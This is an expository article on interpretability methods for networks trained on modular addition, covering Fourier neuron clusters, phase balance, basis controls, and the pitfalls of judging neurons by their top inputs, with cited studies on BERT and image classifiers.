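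Tiwari and colleagues examined whole layers, scoring all 512 neurons of their p = 97 networks against all 48 frequencies. In the baseline network, which had no norm penalty, no neuron clearly matched one frequency. That network never generalized, so this result describes a layer in a network that memorizes its training pairs. With the penalty, clean groups of about ten neurons formed at each frequency. A third network, with strong weight decay instead of the penalty, also reached 100% test accuracy, but its groups were noisier and skewed toward low frequencies, so a network can add correctly without perfectly clean groups.

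Their score probably exaggerates the untidiness. For each frequency, they correlated a neuron's activation with a sine and with a cosine of a, and kept the larger absolute value. A preactivation made of equal waves in a and b is perfectly pure, but its correlation with the best-aligned wave in a is only 0.71, and the score drops to 0.5 if the peak of its wave in a falls midway between those of the sine and the cosine. However, they scored all three networks the same way, so this flaw is unlikely to explain the large difference between the networks.

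A neuron can also have one clear frequency without following a sine wave. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained plain ReLU networks with 256 neurons on addition modulo 97. Most neurons' incoming weights were close to square waves, staying near one positive or one negative value and taking intermediate values only where the sign changed. The ReLU network with p = 23 in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* learned weights close to single cosines, so ReLU alone does not determine the shape.

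A square wave of frequency k is the sum of a wave at k and harmonics at 3k, 5k and so on, with heights in the ratio 1 to 1/3 to 1/5. In Swaroop's wider networks, the relative heights at 3k and 5k rose to 0.22 and 0.07, so the learned weights lay between a cosine and a perfect square wave.

The square shape may help the network. Swaroop built networks directly from ideal waves with random phases. With 256 ReLU neurons, networks with square incoming weights and cosine outgoing weights were right on 98.5% of pairs, compared with 97.9% for networks that used cosines for both. With squaring in place of ReLU, using cosines for both did better.

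Harmonics cause two problems for a ranking. A perfect square wave has only 8/π², or about 81%, of its variance at its main frequency. A cut-off of 85% would exclude such a neuron as impure, although it has a single period and a clear function. Harmonics can also put a neuron on the wrong list. When p = 97 and k = 20, the harmonic at 3k = 60 has the same values as a wave of frequency 37, because 97 − 60 = 37. Swaroop's networks had roughly five structured neurons per frequency, with fairly uniform amplitudes, so a top ten for frequency 37 would probably contain the five neurons that belong there, followed by neurons of frequency 20.

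### Controls for the choice of basis

A **shuffled-label test** renames the inputs at random, using the same renaming for every neuron, and recomputes all the scores. Each neuron keeps the same values and therefore the same variance, but the shuffle breaks up any wave that depends on the order of the inputs. In a plain network, this only requires reordering the weights, not retraining. For a list of 113 values, the largest frequency share after a shuffle averages about 8%. Repeating the shuffle for the whole layer shows how high the winning neuron's score can go by chance.

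A layer can also score below the shuffled level, which suggests that its neurons are regular in some other order. For example, a pure wave in the discrete logarithm has a largest ordinary share of at most 3.6%.

Running the whole analysis on an untrained network with random weights tests whether the method itself creates the structure it finds. In one of Swaroop's experiments, networks trained with 30% of the labels wrong got only 0.4% of the held-out pairs right. Swaroop read off each neuron's main frequency and phases, then replaced its weights with ideal waves that matched them. The resulting networks got 95.8% of the same pairs right, but this improvement could have come entirely from the ideal waves. When Swaroop applied the same procedure to random weights, accuracy was about 1 in 97, the same as guessing, so the information must have come from the trained weights.

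The experiment also shows that a basis can fit the neurons well in a network that fails at the task. The noisy networks had neurons with the right frequencies and correctly aligned phases, but still gave wrong answers almost every time.

One check is to score the same neurons in a second basis that could also plausibly fit the task. Nguyen does this, and the gap between 0 and 496 neurons is hard to attribute to chance. Nguyen doesn't report a control with shuffled labels or an untrained network, which would have shown how many neurons pass 85% when there is nothing to find.

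One can sometimes derive the candidates in advance, as *Probability-Signature Dynamics* does from the training data. In modular addition, fixing a makes the answers for b = 0, 1, 2, … a shifted copy of the list of numbers, and the Fourier waves are the patterns that every such shift only multiplies by a constant. For XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, the corresponding patterns are the Hadamard functions. Each is 1 or −1, depending on whether the number has an even or odd count of 1s among certain binary digits. After training on XOR of the numbers 0 to 63, the larger neurons' weights concentrated on single Hadamard functions. Ordinary sine waves would have been the wrong choice for XOR, even though the inputs were whole numbers in both tasks.

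The task doesn't always indicate which periods the network uses. When Llama, Meta's language model, calculates with months, it uses periods of 2, 5 and 10 as well as the obvious 12.

**The scores of all the neurons.** A top-ten list doesn't show whether the other neurons score almost as high or close to zero, so it helps to plot the whole layer. Swaroop divided the height of each neuron's largest Fourier component by the average height of all its components. Random values score between 2 and 3. The trained neurons formed two separate groups, most of them above 7.5 and the rest below 5, and moving the boundary anywhere between 6 and 9 made almost no difference. Setting the outputs of the low group to zero changed accuracy by an average of 0.0004. If the basis were wrong, we would expect a single group near the random level, with the top neuron scoring only slightly higher than the next ones.

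The same plot should show each neuron's size. In the main addition experiments of *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, weight decay shrank most of the 2,000 neurons towards zero, while the few that grew had most of their energy at one frequency. A count of pure neurons over the whole layer would make the Fourier basis look like a poor fit, because it counts the shrunken neurons equally with the ones that grew. Size doesn't explain every low count, though. In a much smaller check with p = 7 and 50 neurons, only about half developed a dominant frequency.

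## What a few top neurons leave out

Suppose every neuron in a layer is a clean wave in the right basis. A ranking at frequency 12 might return ten neurons of that frequency and leave out a hundred others with almost the same amplitude. The neurons in a layer that share a dominant frequency form a cluster. They differ mainly in phase, and the network can't add correctly without those phase differences.

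### How the phases in a cluster are related

Yip and colleagues worked out how a cluster of neurons computes its part of the answer in their transformer with constant attention and p = 59. The model's 512 neurons fall into clusters at the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Most neurons are nearly pure on the outgoing side as well as the incoming side, with more than 98% of the variance in their outgoing weights at one frequency. A neuron's incoming and outgoing sides almost always have the same dominant frequency.

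The phases on the two sides are linked as well. Leaving out its amplitude, a neuron's preactivation is close to

½ cos(w_k a + φ) + ½ cos(w_k b + φ),

where w_k is again 2πk/p and φ is the neuron's input phase. Its outgoing weight for candidate c is close to a multiple of cos(w_k c + 2φ), so the output phase is double the input phase. In the frequency-12 cluster, this relation holds with an R² above 0.99. The input phases go all the way around the circle with an average gap of 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons.

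The reason for the doubling becomes clearer when we rewrite the preactivation as a product:

cos(w_k(a − b)/2) · cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ).

The first factor doesn't contain φ, so it is the same for every neuron in the cluster. The second is a wave in the angle w_k(a + b)/2, which the cluster has to double to get the angle that the rotation algorithm needs.

### The sum over a cluster as an integral

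Write x for w_k(a + b)/2 and y for w_k c. Apart from the common factor, a neuron with phase φ adds ReLU[cos(x + φ)] cos(y + 2φ) to the logit for c. If a cluster had infinitely many neurons, with all phases equally represented, its total would be an integral over the full circle:

∫ ReLU[cos(x + φ)] cos(y + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(y − 2x).

Since y − 2x = w_k(c − a − b), the right-hand side is a wave that peaks at the correct answer.

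1. Substitute θ = x + φ. The integral covers a full circle, so shifting its limits has no effect, and the integrand becomes ReLU(cos θ) cos(y − 2x + 2θ).
2. Expand the second cosine into cos(y − 2x) cos 2θ − sin(y − 2x) sin 2θ.
3. Drop the sine part. ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ, while sin 2θ changes sign, so their product integrates to zero.
4. Integrate cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, the half of the circle where the ReLU is not zero. The product equals ½ cos θ + ½ cos 3θ, and the integral is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

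When the common factor is negative, the ReLU passes the other half of the wave, which is equivalent to adding π to every input phase. The output phases then shift by 2π, so the integral stays the same. The common factor therefore affects the result only through its absolute value, |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, which is the extra factor in the Pizza formula.

A real cluster has a finite number of neurons, so it approximates the integral with a sum. Yip and colleagues treat each neuron as a rectangle under a curve. The neuron's phase sets the rectangle's position, its weights set the width, and the value of the integrand sets the height. In their main network, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also derived an upper limit on the error, between 48% and 70%, from the phases and weights alone, without running the network on every pair. This limit is much higher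 than the true error, but any limit below 100% proves that the cluster approximates the integral to some degree.

The researchers repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different random starts. In 100 of these, every neuron had the same dominant frequency on both sides. They counted the phases as roughly uniform if the average gap between neighbouring phases was larger than the standard deviation of the gaps, and 54 of the 100 networks passed. This is a loose test, because a set of independent random phases would pass it about half the time.

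The integration error is better evidence of balance. For frequency 12, Yip and colleagues measured an error of 5% of the signal, whereas 116 random phases with equal weights would typically give about 25%. Across the 100 networks, 82% of the clusters had errors below 10%. Trained clusters are therefore considerably better balanced than random ones, though their phases are unevenly spaced.

### One neuron compared with five

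When a = b, the common factor is 1 and the correct answer is 2a. A neuron with φ = 0 has activation ReLU(cos w_k a) and outgoing weights cos w_k c. The activation scales what the neuron adds to the logits, but whenever the neuron fires, it adds the most to candidate 0. For p = 59, it fires on 29 of the 59 pairs with a = b, and 0 is the correct answer for only one of them.

Suppose five neurons of frequency 1 have evenly spaced phases and a = b = 10, so the correct answer is 20.

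| Input phase | Activation | Candidate whose logit it raises most |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.48 | 0 |
| 72° | 0 | none |
| 144° | 0 | none |
| 216° | 0.12 | 47 |
| 288° | 0.98 | 24 |

Each of the three active neurons raises some other logit more than it raises the logit for 20. But their sum is a single wave in c that peaks at 19.8, so 20 gets the highest logit of any whole number. For every a and b, the peak is within about 1.5 degrees of the correct answer, and neighbouring candidates are 6.1 degrees apart, so these five neurons rank the correct answer first on all 3,481 pairs. The margin is very small, which is why the network also needs other frequencies.

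We can find the remaining error by writing the ReLU of a wave as a sum of waves:

ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/π)[(1/3) cos 2θ − (1/15) cos 4θ + (1/35) cos 6θ − (1/63) cos 8θ + …].

The signal comes from the cos 2θ term. Averaging over five evenly spaced phases removes all the other terms except those at 8θ, 12θ, 18θ and so on. The largest of these, at 8θ, is (1/63)/(1/3) = 1/21 the size of the signal, or 4.8%. The smaller terms can add to it or partly cancel it. The total is about 6% below the integral at a = b = c = 0, and the worst error is about 11%.

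A researcher who keeps the top three or four neurons may get a much worse approximation, even if their phases are perfectly spaced.

| Evenly spaced neurons | Largest error term relative to the signal |
|---|---|
| 3 | 236% |
| 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 4.8% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 2.1% |

Six neurons do worse than five because doubling six evenly spaced phases gives only three distinct output phases. Four neurons give only two, so their sum can peak only at candidate 0 or on the opposite side of the circle.

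*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* also reports that a single-frequency neuron adds the most to one fixed output (or to a set of equivalent outputs if p is not prime), while a whole cluster can add the most to any output. In one of the paper's networks, adding 2 to both inputs shifted the clusters' outputs by about 4, as it should, though a cluster with only four neurons was less accurate. Even a completely accurate plot of the top neuron's preactivation may therefore not explain how the network gets 20 from 10 and 10.

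### Ranking by the cosine alone

Phase also affects which neurons reach the top of a list. A wave with amplitude A and phase φ splits into

A cos(w_k s + φ) = A cos φ cos(w_k s) − A sin φ sin(w_k s),

so its cosine part is A cos φ. A researcher who projects preactivations only on a cosine will favour neurons with phases near 0° or 180°. For example, a neuron with A = 5 and a phase of 80° scores 0.87, which puts it below a neuron with A = 1 and a phase of zero.

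The doubled output phase makes this bias worse. Suppose a cluster of frequency 1 has 50 neurons with equal amplitudes and evenly spaced phases. The ten neurons whose cosine parts have the largest absolute values have phases within 14.4° of 0° or 180°. After doubling, all ten output phases are within 28.8° of zero. For p = 59, their combined output can only peak within five steps of candidate 0, so it can never rank the other 48 candidates first. This selection would make the cluster appear to produce only answers near zero.

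Ranking by amplitude removes the bias, because the sine and cosine parts together give A for every phase.

Even an unbiased ranking can produce an unbalanced top set. If amplitudes are nearly equal and unrelated to phase, the phases of the top ten neurons are effectively random. With ten random phases, the error is typically larger than the signal, and matching five evenly spaced phases would take several thousand random ones. A researcher who needs a small set that still adds correctly would do better to choose the neurons closest to seven evenly spaced phases, provided their amplitudes are similar.

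### Balance across phases and frequencies

If the neurons square their preactivations, as in the theoretical analysis by He and colleagues, a neuron with phase φ adds to the logit for c a multiple of

cos²(w_k(a − b)/2) · [cos(w_k(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(w_k c + 2φ) + cos(w_k(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is the signal. The second is twice as high as the signal and peaks at the same candidate for all inputs. In a single ReLU neuron, the corresponding term is three times as high as the signal.

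He et al. call the conditions that make the unwanted terms cancel "diversification." Within a cluster, the cosine and sine of 2φ must each average to zero, and so must those of 4φ. With squaring, three evenly spaced phases are enough to satisfy this exactly. Every frequency must also have the same number of neurons, and the neurons must have matching magnitudes.

The trained ReLU network, with p = 23, came close to this balance. In the cluster the researchers plotted, the average cosines and sines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ were all near zero. The largest unwanted terms for ReLU depend on these four multiples, so computing these averages is a quick way to check whether a top set is balanced.

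He and colleagues prove that, with full diversification, the waves from all frequencies add up to spikes. The largest is at c = a + b, and two others half as high are at c = 2a and c = 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the network gives its highest logit to 8 and smaller peaks to 6 and 10. The false peaks come from the factor cos²(w_k(a − b)/2), so balancing the phases doesn't remove them. The network can still give the correct answer a probability close to 1 if its weights are large enough, because the softmax that turns logits into probabilities amplifies the gap between the peaks. A list of top neurons for a single frequency leaves out the neurons for the other ten, and without them the logits form a broad wave instead of a spike.

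Replacing the ReLU after training with the absolute value or the square of the preactivation z left accuracy at 100%, but replacing it with z itself or z³ cut accuracy to about 4%, close to guessing. This is because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 terms cancel across a cluster with balanced phases, and the |z|/2 terms produce the signal. An individual neuron's activations look quite different under ReLU and the absolute value, but the balanced network gives the same answers with both.

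Networks with a learned embedding typically use only a few of the possible frequencies, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* gives a partly heuristic proof that the number needed grows with the logarithm of p. For p = 59, about four randomly chosen frequencies give a 50% chance that the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by at least 16% of its own value. The main network of Yip and colleagues has four frequencies.

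### Smaller waves at other frequencies

Yip and colleagues found a reason to keep a neuron's second-largest wave even when the largest one explains 96% of the variance. Their network's constant attention should have led to Pizza, but the Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the logits, while the Clock formula explained 98%. When they kept only the contribution of |z|/2, Pizza explained 99% and Clock 85%. The missing part of the explanation therefore had to come from z/2.

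In almost every neuron of this network, the second-largest wave had twice the main frequency. Neurons of frequency 12 had a second wave at 24, and those of frequency 22 had one at 15, because 59 − 44 = 15. The phase of the second wave was about 2φ + π. Since z/2 is linear, each wave in z passes through it unchanged. We can multiply the second wave by the outgoing weight and average over all phases:

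- The wave in a gives −½ cos(w_k(2a − c)).
- The wave in b gives −½ cos(w_k(2b − c)).
- Their sum is −cos(w_k(a − b)) cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

The result is another wave that depends on a + b − c, multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. The main mechanism is weakest when the Pizza factor |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| is close to zero. There, cos(w_k(a − b)) is close to −1, so the extra wave adds to the logit of the correct answer. A researcher who replaced the top neuron with a pure wave would get an excellent fit to its preactivation but miss the small second wave that provides this correction.

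Across the 151 networks, around 84% of neurons had their second-largest wave at twice the main frequency. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* trained 500 networks for each architecture and width, from 512 neurons to more than 16,000, and found that secondary waves faded as the layers got wider. Before fitting the waves, the researchers removed neurons whose highest preactivation over all inputs was below 0.01. This is a published example of selecting neurons by raw preactivation, but the purpose was to discard dead neurons rather than to pick out important ones.

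The same study found that some of what it calls fine-tuning neurons have a frequency halfway between two whole numbers. A wave that completes 6½ cycles between 0 and p doesn't end where it began, so no single wave in the Fourier basis matches it. Its variance is spread over several frequencies, typically with about 40% at each of the two nearest.

According to the main text, fine-tuning neurons are rare in very wide networks, but an appendix gives an estimate that about 25% of runs contained them. They seem to matter little in practice. In one network, two clusters consisted of four fine-tuning neurons each, and deleting either cluster hardly changed the accuracy.

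### When one neuron can represent its cluster

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue for studying a cluster of neurons as a single object. They put the cluster's preactivations in a table, with a row for each input pair and a column for each neuron, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation. They compared four architectures, including transformers with constant attention and with learned attention. Zhong and colleagues had associated constant attention with Pizza and learned attention with Clock.

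In both transformers, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the input pairs formed a disc when plotted on them. This was true even of a trained Clock network that Zhong and colleagues released. An architecture that kept the embeddings of a and b separate needed four components, each explaining about 25% of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock and Pizza networks use essentially the same representation, which is hard to see from a few neurons.

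Summaries of whole clusters can hide unusual members. According to the paper's appendix, a few neurons in the transformers with learned attention also contain a wave in a + b. These neurons appear only as faint patches in a plot of the cluster's total activation.

Looking at one neuron can still be enough if the members of a cluster are copies of one another at different phases, because the top neuron and a list of phases then describe all of them. The second waves that Yip and colleagues found are consistent with this assumption, since shifting a pattern by φ shifts a wave of twice the frequency by 2φ. A researcher can test the assumption in three ways.

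1. **Count the components.** When a and b share a phase, each preactivation is cos φ times one fixed pattern minus sin φ times another, so two components should explain nearly all the variance. If the two have equal shares, then the average of the cosine and sine of 2φ, weighted by squared amplitude, is zero. If one component explains almost everything, then the phases lie close together or on opposite sides of the circle.
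2. **Compare the outgoing weights.** Each output phase should be double the input phase. The product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing amplitudes, which rescaling can't change, should be about the same for every member.
3. **Substitute shifted copies.** Replace every member with a copy of the top neuron, shifted to that member's phase and with its output phase shifted by twice as much, and measure how much the logits change.

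The first check covers only the incoming side. The third check is the most demanding because it tests the top neuron's exact shape as well as its frequency.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* made a similar substitution with fitted waves. Plain networks with one to four hidden layers kept 100% test accuracy under most of the training settings tested. In the transformers, these single-frequency waves fitted well only in the first layer.

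The assumption fails in a substantial minority of networks, at least by the strictest count. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and 24 of them had ten or more neurons whose incoming and outgoing frequencies didn't match. In 78 of the 100 networks with no mismatches, input and output phases were closely related (R² above 0.9) at every important frequency. The other 22 each had at least one cluster with neurons whose output phases could not be predicted reliably from their preactivations.

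## Why the most exciting inputs can mislead about a neuron

After choosing a neuron, a researcher has to find out what it computes, and often starts by looking at its top inputs, the ones on which its value is highest. For a neuron that follows a wave, these inputs can suggest that it computes something quite different.

### Twenty-five pairs from a wave

Take p = 113 and a neuron without a bias whose preactivation is

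z(a, b) = cos(2π·5a/113) + cos(2π·5b/113).

This is a perfectly clean neuron of frequency 5. Its top 25 inputs are exactly the pairs where a and b are both in {0, 23, 45, 68, 90}.

The first cosine depends only on the remainder of 5a after division by 113, and it is highest when that remainder is close to 0 or 113. The five numbers in the set have remainders 0, 2, 112, 1 and 111, and no other number has a remainder as close. The lowest preactivation among the 25 pairs is 1.9876, for example at (23, 90). The best pairs outside the list, such as (0, 22), reach only 1.9861.

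Someone who sees only these 25 pairs may well conclude that the neuron detects special numbers. We can build a neuron that does this by adding a bias of −1.987. Its preactivation is positive only on those 25 pairs, so a ReLU outputs zero on the other 12,744. The two neurons have the same top 25 inputs in the same order, but the original neuron is active on 6,385 pairs, half of the grid.

A plot of the activations over the full grid shows the difference. With b fixed at 0, the original neuron's preactivation falls from 2 at a = 0 to about 0 at a = 11, then rises to 1.99 at a = 23. This cycle occurs five times as a runs from 0 to 113. The top 25 pairs account for only about 1% of the neuron's total activation.

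An alert reader might guess that a wave is involved because the five numbers are 22 or 23 apart, but other frequencies don't always give this clue. At every frequency from 1 to 56, a neuron of this form has 25 top pairs built from five numbers, because changing the frequency only changes which numbers have the remainders closest to zero. At frequency 1 the numbers are 0, 1, 2, 111 and 112, which looks like a preference for the two ends of the range. At frequency 50 they are 0, 9, 52, 61 and 104, which few people would recognize as a wave.

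A researcher who also lists the pairs with the lowest preactivations has a much better reason to suspect a wave. In the frequency-5 neuron's 16 lowest pairs, both numbers come from {11, 34, 79, 102}, roughly halfway between neighbouring numbers in the top list. Activations can't provide this second list, because the ReLU outputs zero for all 6,384 pairs with negative preactivations.

### The BERT study of 2021

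The classic warning about top inputs comes from a study of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is old and small by current standards, so the figures below don't measure today's models. The experiment is still worth knowing in detail because the top inputs looked so convincing.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran an unmodified copy of BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets. For each sentence, they took the final layer's 768 outputs at a special position at the start of the text, which serve as a summary of the sentence. They called each output a neuron, although it is not a hidden unit with a ReLU. Then they sorted the sentences by a neuron's value and read the top ten from each dataset.

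Neuron 221 shows what happened.

| Dataset | Sentences | What the printed top sentences have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They open with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

The fourth dataset was a random sample of 203,736 items from Wikipedia. Each of these lists suggests a different function for neuron 221, though any one of them would have seemed conclusive on its own.

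To check that they weren't imagining the patterns, the researchers labelled sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones, though they knew which dataset it came from. Two people read each set. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, both readers found a pattern 80% of the time, compared with 14% for 29 random sets. So the top sentences did have something in common, but across the datasets a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

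The researchers also sorted sentences by 33 random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of the 768 numbers. Both readers found a pattern in 82% of the resulting sets. Because arbitrary mixtures produce equally coherent lists, a coherent list of top sentences is no evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect to three causes. First, the datasets occupy separate regions of the space of sentence summaries, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Second, sentences with similar content lie close together in that space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to be neighbours and resemble one another even if the direction itself means nothing. The researchers tested this by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours.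 The two sets overlapped more for directions with a visible pattern (a score of 0.026) than for directions without one (0.010). Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One reader found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

Outliers explain only part of the result. In the Quora data, the most distant 1% of sentences accounted for 48% of all top-ten places, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% or even 10%.

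The study did find that some of BERT's neurons have a consistent relation to particular words, but a top-ten list is a poor way to find them. The researchers split each dataset into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, where chance would give 1.7%. It held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs.

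A narrow dataset would have the same effect on our frequency-5 neuron. If a researcher tests it only on numbers from 0 to 15, the top nine pairs are those made from 0, 1 and 2, and the neuron seems to respond most to small numbers. On numbers from 60 to 75, the top nine pairs are those made from 67, 68 and 69. The same wave produces both lists. In modular addition, a researcher can avoid the problem by running all p² pairs, but nobody can run a language model on every possible text.

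### How much of a neuron's effect lies below the top

Top inputs would still be a good summary if they accounted for most of a neuron's effect on the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They treated each channel, which applies one filter across the whole image, as a neuron and averaged its values to get one activation per image. They set one neuron at a time to zero, ran the network on the ImageNet validation images, and recorded how much the accuracy and the loss changed on each image. They defined a neuron's effect on an image as the average of the two changes, each scaled by the network's total. They then sorted the images by the neuron's activation and added up the absolute effects, starting from the highest activation.

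| Images included, highest activations first | Share of effect, all layers | First layer | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

On average, a top-15 image accounts for about nine times as much of a neuron's effect as a typical image, so it is reasonable to look at those images first. But 15 images are too few to explain the neuron. MILAN, an automated method, describes a neuron from its top 15 images, which together account for only about a quarter of one percent of the effect. The effect is more concentrated in the top images in later layers, but even in the last block the top tenth of images accounts for less than half of it.

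The most exciting inputs are less misleading when a neuron's lower activations come from weaker versions of the same thing, as they sometimes do. For example, neuron 140 in the last block responds to birds over most of its range, with different kinds of bird at different levels. Neuron 136 activates most on snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and descriptions based on its top images mention only the snow, but at lower levels it responds mainly to dogs and similar animals.

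In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) used a clustering algorithm to divide each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of three labelled concepts, such as "building OR sky OR road", that best overlapped the image regions where the unit's activation fell in that range. Earlier methods of this kind used only the top 0.5% of activations.

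In ResNet18, another image classifier, many units responded to more specific concepts as their activation rose. Unit 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly particular settings. Other units responded to unrelated concepts in different activation ranges, such as unit 368, which responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks. After inspecting 128 units by hand, La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. An earlier study had found 31% using only the highest activations. The researchers describe their judgments as subjective, and using five labels per unit instead of one also tends to raise the figure because it gives more chances to find a mismatch.

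Low activations don't always carry a specific meaning. In ResNet18, the lowest activation range got a vague label, such as "black OR blue OR grey", for 93% of units, the second-lowest for 37%, and the third-lowest for only 1%. The researchers got the same kind of label for every range in untrained networks, so they treat such labels as the method's default output when there is nothing to find.

In DenseNet161, which has no ReLU at the layer in question, 95% of units had vague labels in the middle range, close to zero. Only 5% had them in the lowest range, the same as in the highest. Strongly negative values can evidently be as specific as strongly positive ones, but a list of top inputs leaves them out.

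Even values near zero are informative for a Fourier neuron, because a wave's zero crossings determine its frequency and phase just as well as its peaks do. Labelled concepts don't include "a quarter of the way round the circle", so a search over them could make that range look vague even though the neuron is behaving regularly.

### Pictures that change while the network doesn't

Researchers who study image networks often generate an input instead of choosing one from a dataset. They start from noise and adjust the pixels until a unit's activation is as high as possible. The result, called a feature visualization, is in effect a synthetic top input.

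*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) showed that someone with access to a network's weights can make these pictures show almost anything, while the network classifies ordinary images nearly as well as before. Its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7% in one case and didn't change in another. Oikarinen and Weng cite other work that reached a similar conclusion about descriptions based on a neuron's highest activations. The reason is that the highest point of a function is a tiny part of it, so one can change the function there and leave it almost unchanged on the inputs the network normally receives.

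Deliberate tampering is a concern when auditing somebody else's network, but hardly for a researcher who trained a small addition network personally. However, Geirhos and colleagues found related problems in networks that nobody had altered. In three ResNets, between 2.3% and 4.4% of units had zero activation on every image in the ImageNet training set. Only 0.2% to 0.7% of whole channels were silent, but their visualizations looked as rich as those of active channels. Memana's dead neuron is a similar case in modular addition, since it has a large preactivation amplitude but never fires.

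They also compared how a network processes generated pictures and real photographs of the same class. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers of Inception-V1, an image classifier, the activations for photographs of crocodiles were no more similar to those for generated crocodiles than to those for photographs of flowers or pizza. A generated picture can therefore excite a unit strongly through a path in the network that real images seldom activate. The top inputs from a dataset avoid this particular problem because they are real inputs.

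*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives an example, credited to Ferenc Huszár, of an optimal input that is unlike everything the neuron usually responds to. A neuron that detects random noise, such as the static on an untuned television, might have a plain grey square as its optimal input. Grey is the average of all noise images, and the probability density of noise is highest at the average, even though actual samples almost never come near it. The grey square would correctly show where the neuron's value peaks, but a viewer would learn almost nothing about static from it.

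### What top inputs are good for

Top inputs are easy to collect. A program can keep a short running list for each neuron as it goes through a large body of text, without storing the rest. The lists can also suggest possibilities a researcher hadn't considered. Leavitt and Morcos, who are among the sharper critics of intuitive methods, accept them as long as researchers treat the resulting intuition as a hypothesis that a later test could refute. By that standard, the list {0, 23, 45, 68, 90} is a success if it leads someone to suspect a period of 22.6 and plot the grid.

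Experiments with people also support the practice. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images that strongly excited a feature map (a channel) in Inception-V1, then asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. Participants were right 92% of the time when the references were real photographs and 82% when they were synthetic visualizations. Those who saw no references were right about 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. Experts and laypeople performed about equally, and results did not differ significantly between feature maps picked for being especially clear and ones picked at random.

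Participants were 73% accurate when they saw a single strongly exciting photograph. They tended to do better with nine reference images than with one, and better still when they also saw images that excited the feature map least. Similarly, in the addition example, the lowest pairs made the wave easier to guess.

These results are good, but the task was deliberately easy. Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best performance possible, so they chose one new photograph with a very high activation and one with a very low activation. Someone who believed the special-pairs theory of our neuron would also do well on such a test, because they would correctly pick (23, 68) over (11, 34). But the theory would not help them choose between (6, 0) and (11, 11), whose preactivations are 0.90 and −1.99, because neither pair is on the list.

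A harder test gave weaker support. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two versions of a photograph that strongly excited a unit, each with a square covering a different patch. Participants had to say which version would produce the higher activation, which requires knowing what part of the image the unit responds to. Without reference images they were right 60% of the time, apparently by using common sense about what matters in a photograph. With references they were right 66% to 68% of the time, whether the references were synthetic images, real ones or a mixture. The references helped slightly, and the test again started from images near the top of the unit's activation range.

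### Sampling the whole range and testing predictions

For modular addition, the simplest remedy is to plot all of a neuron's preactivations. A 113 × 113 picture shows the wave, its phase and any second frequency, and a researcher who ranked the neurons using recorded preactivations already has the data. If the grid is too large, as when adding four numbers modulo 47, one can sort the inputs by preactivation, split them into ten equal groups and draw a few from each. The sample should include negative preactivations, especially when the model uses a smooth nonlinearity that lets some negative values through. Llama has a neuron whose activations are always negative, so its top inputs are those on which its activation is closest to zero.

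A description of a neuron should predict its values on inputs that weren't used to write it. Suppose we describe each of our two neurons as "active when both numbers are in {0, 23, 45, 68, 90}" and correlate that description (1 for yes, 0 for no) with the neuron's activation over the full grid. The correlation is 0.88 for the biased neuron and 0.12 for the original, although their top 25 inputs are identical.

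Checking the description against top inputs alone can't reveal this or penalize a description that is too broad. For example, "Both numbers are below 100" fits all 25 top pairs but is almost uninformative. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to earlier human studies, which measured only recall, the fraction of highly active inputs that fit the description. Those studies ignored inputs that fit the description but didn't excite the neuron.

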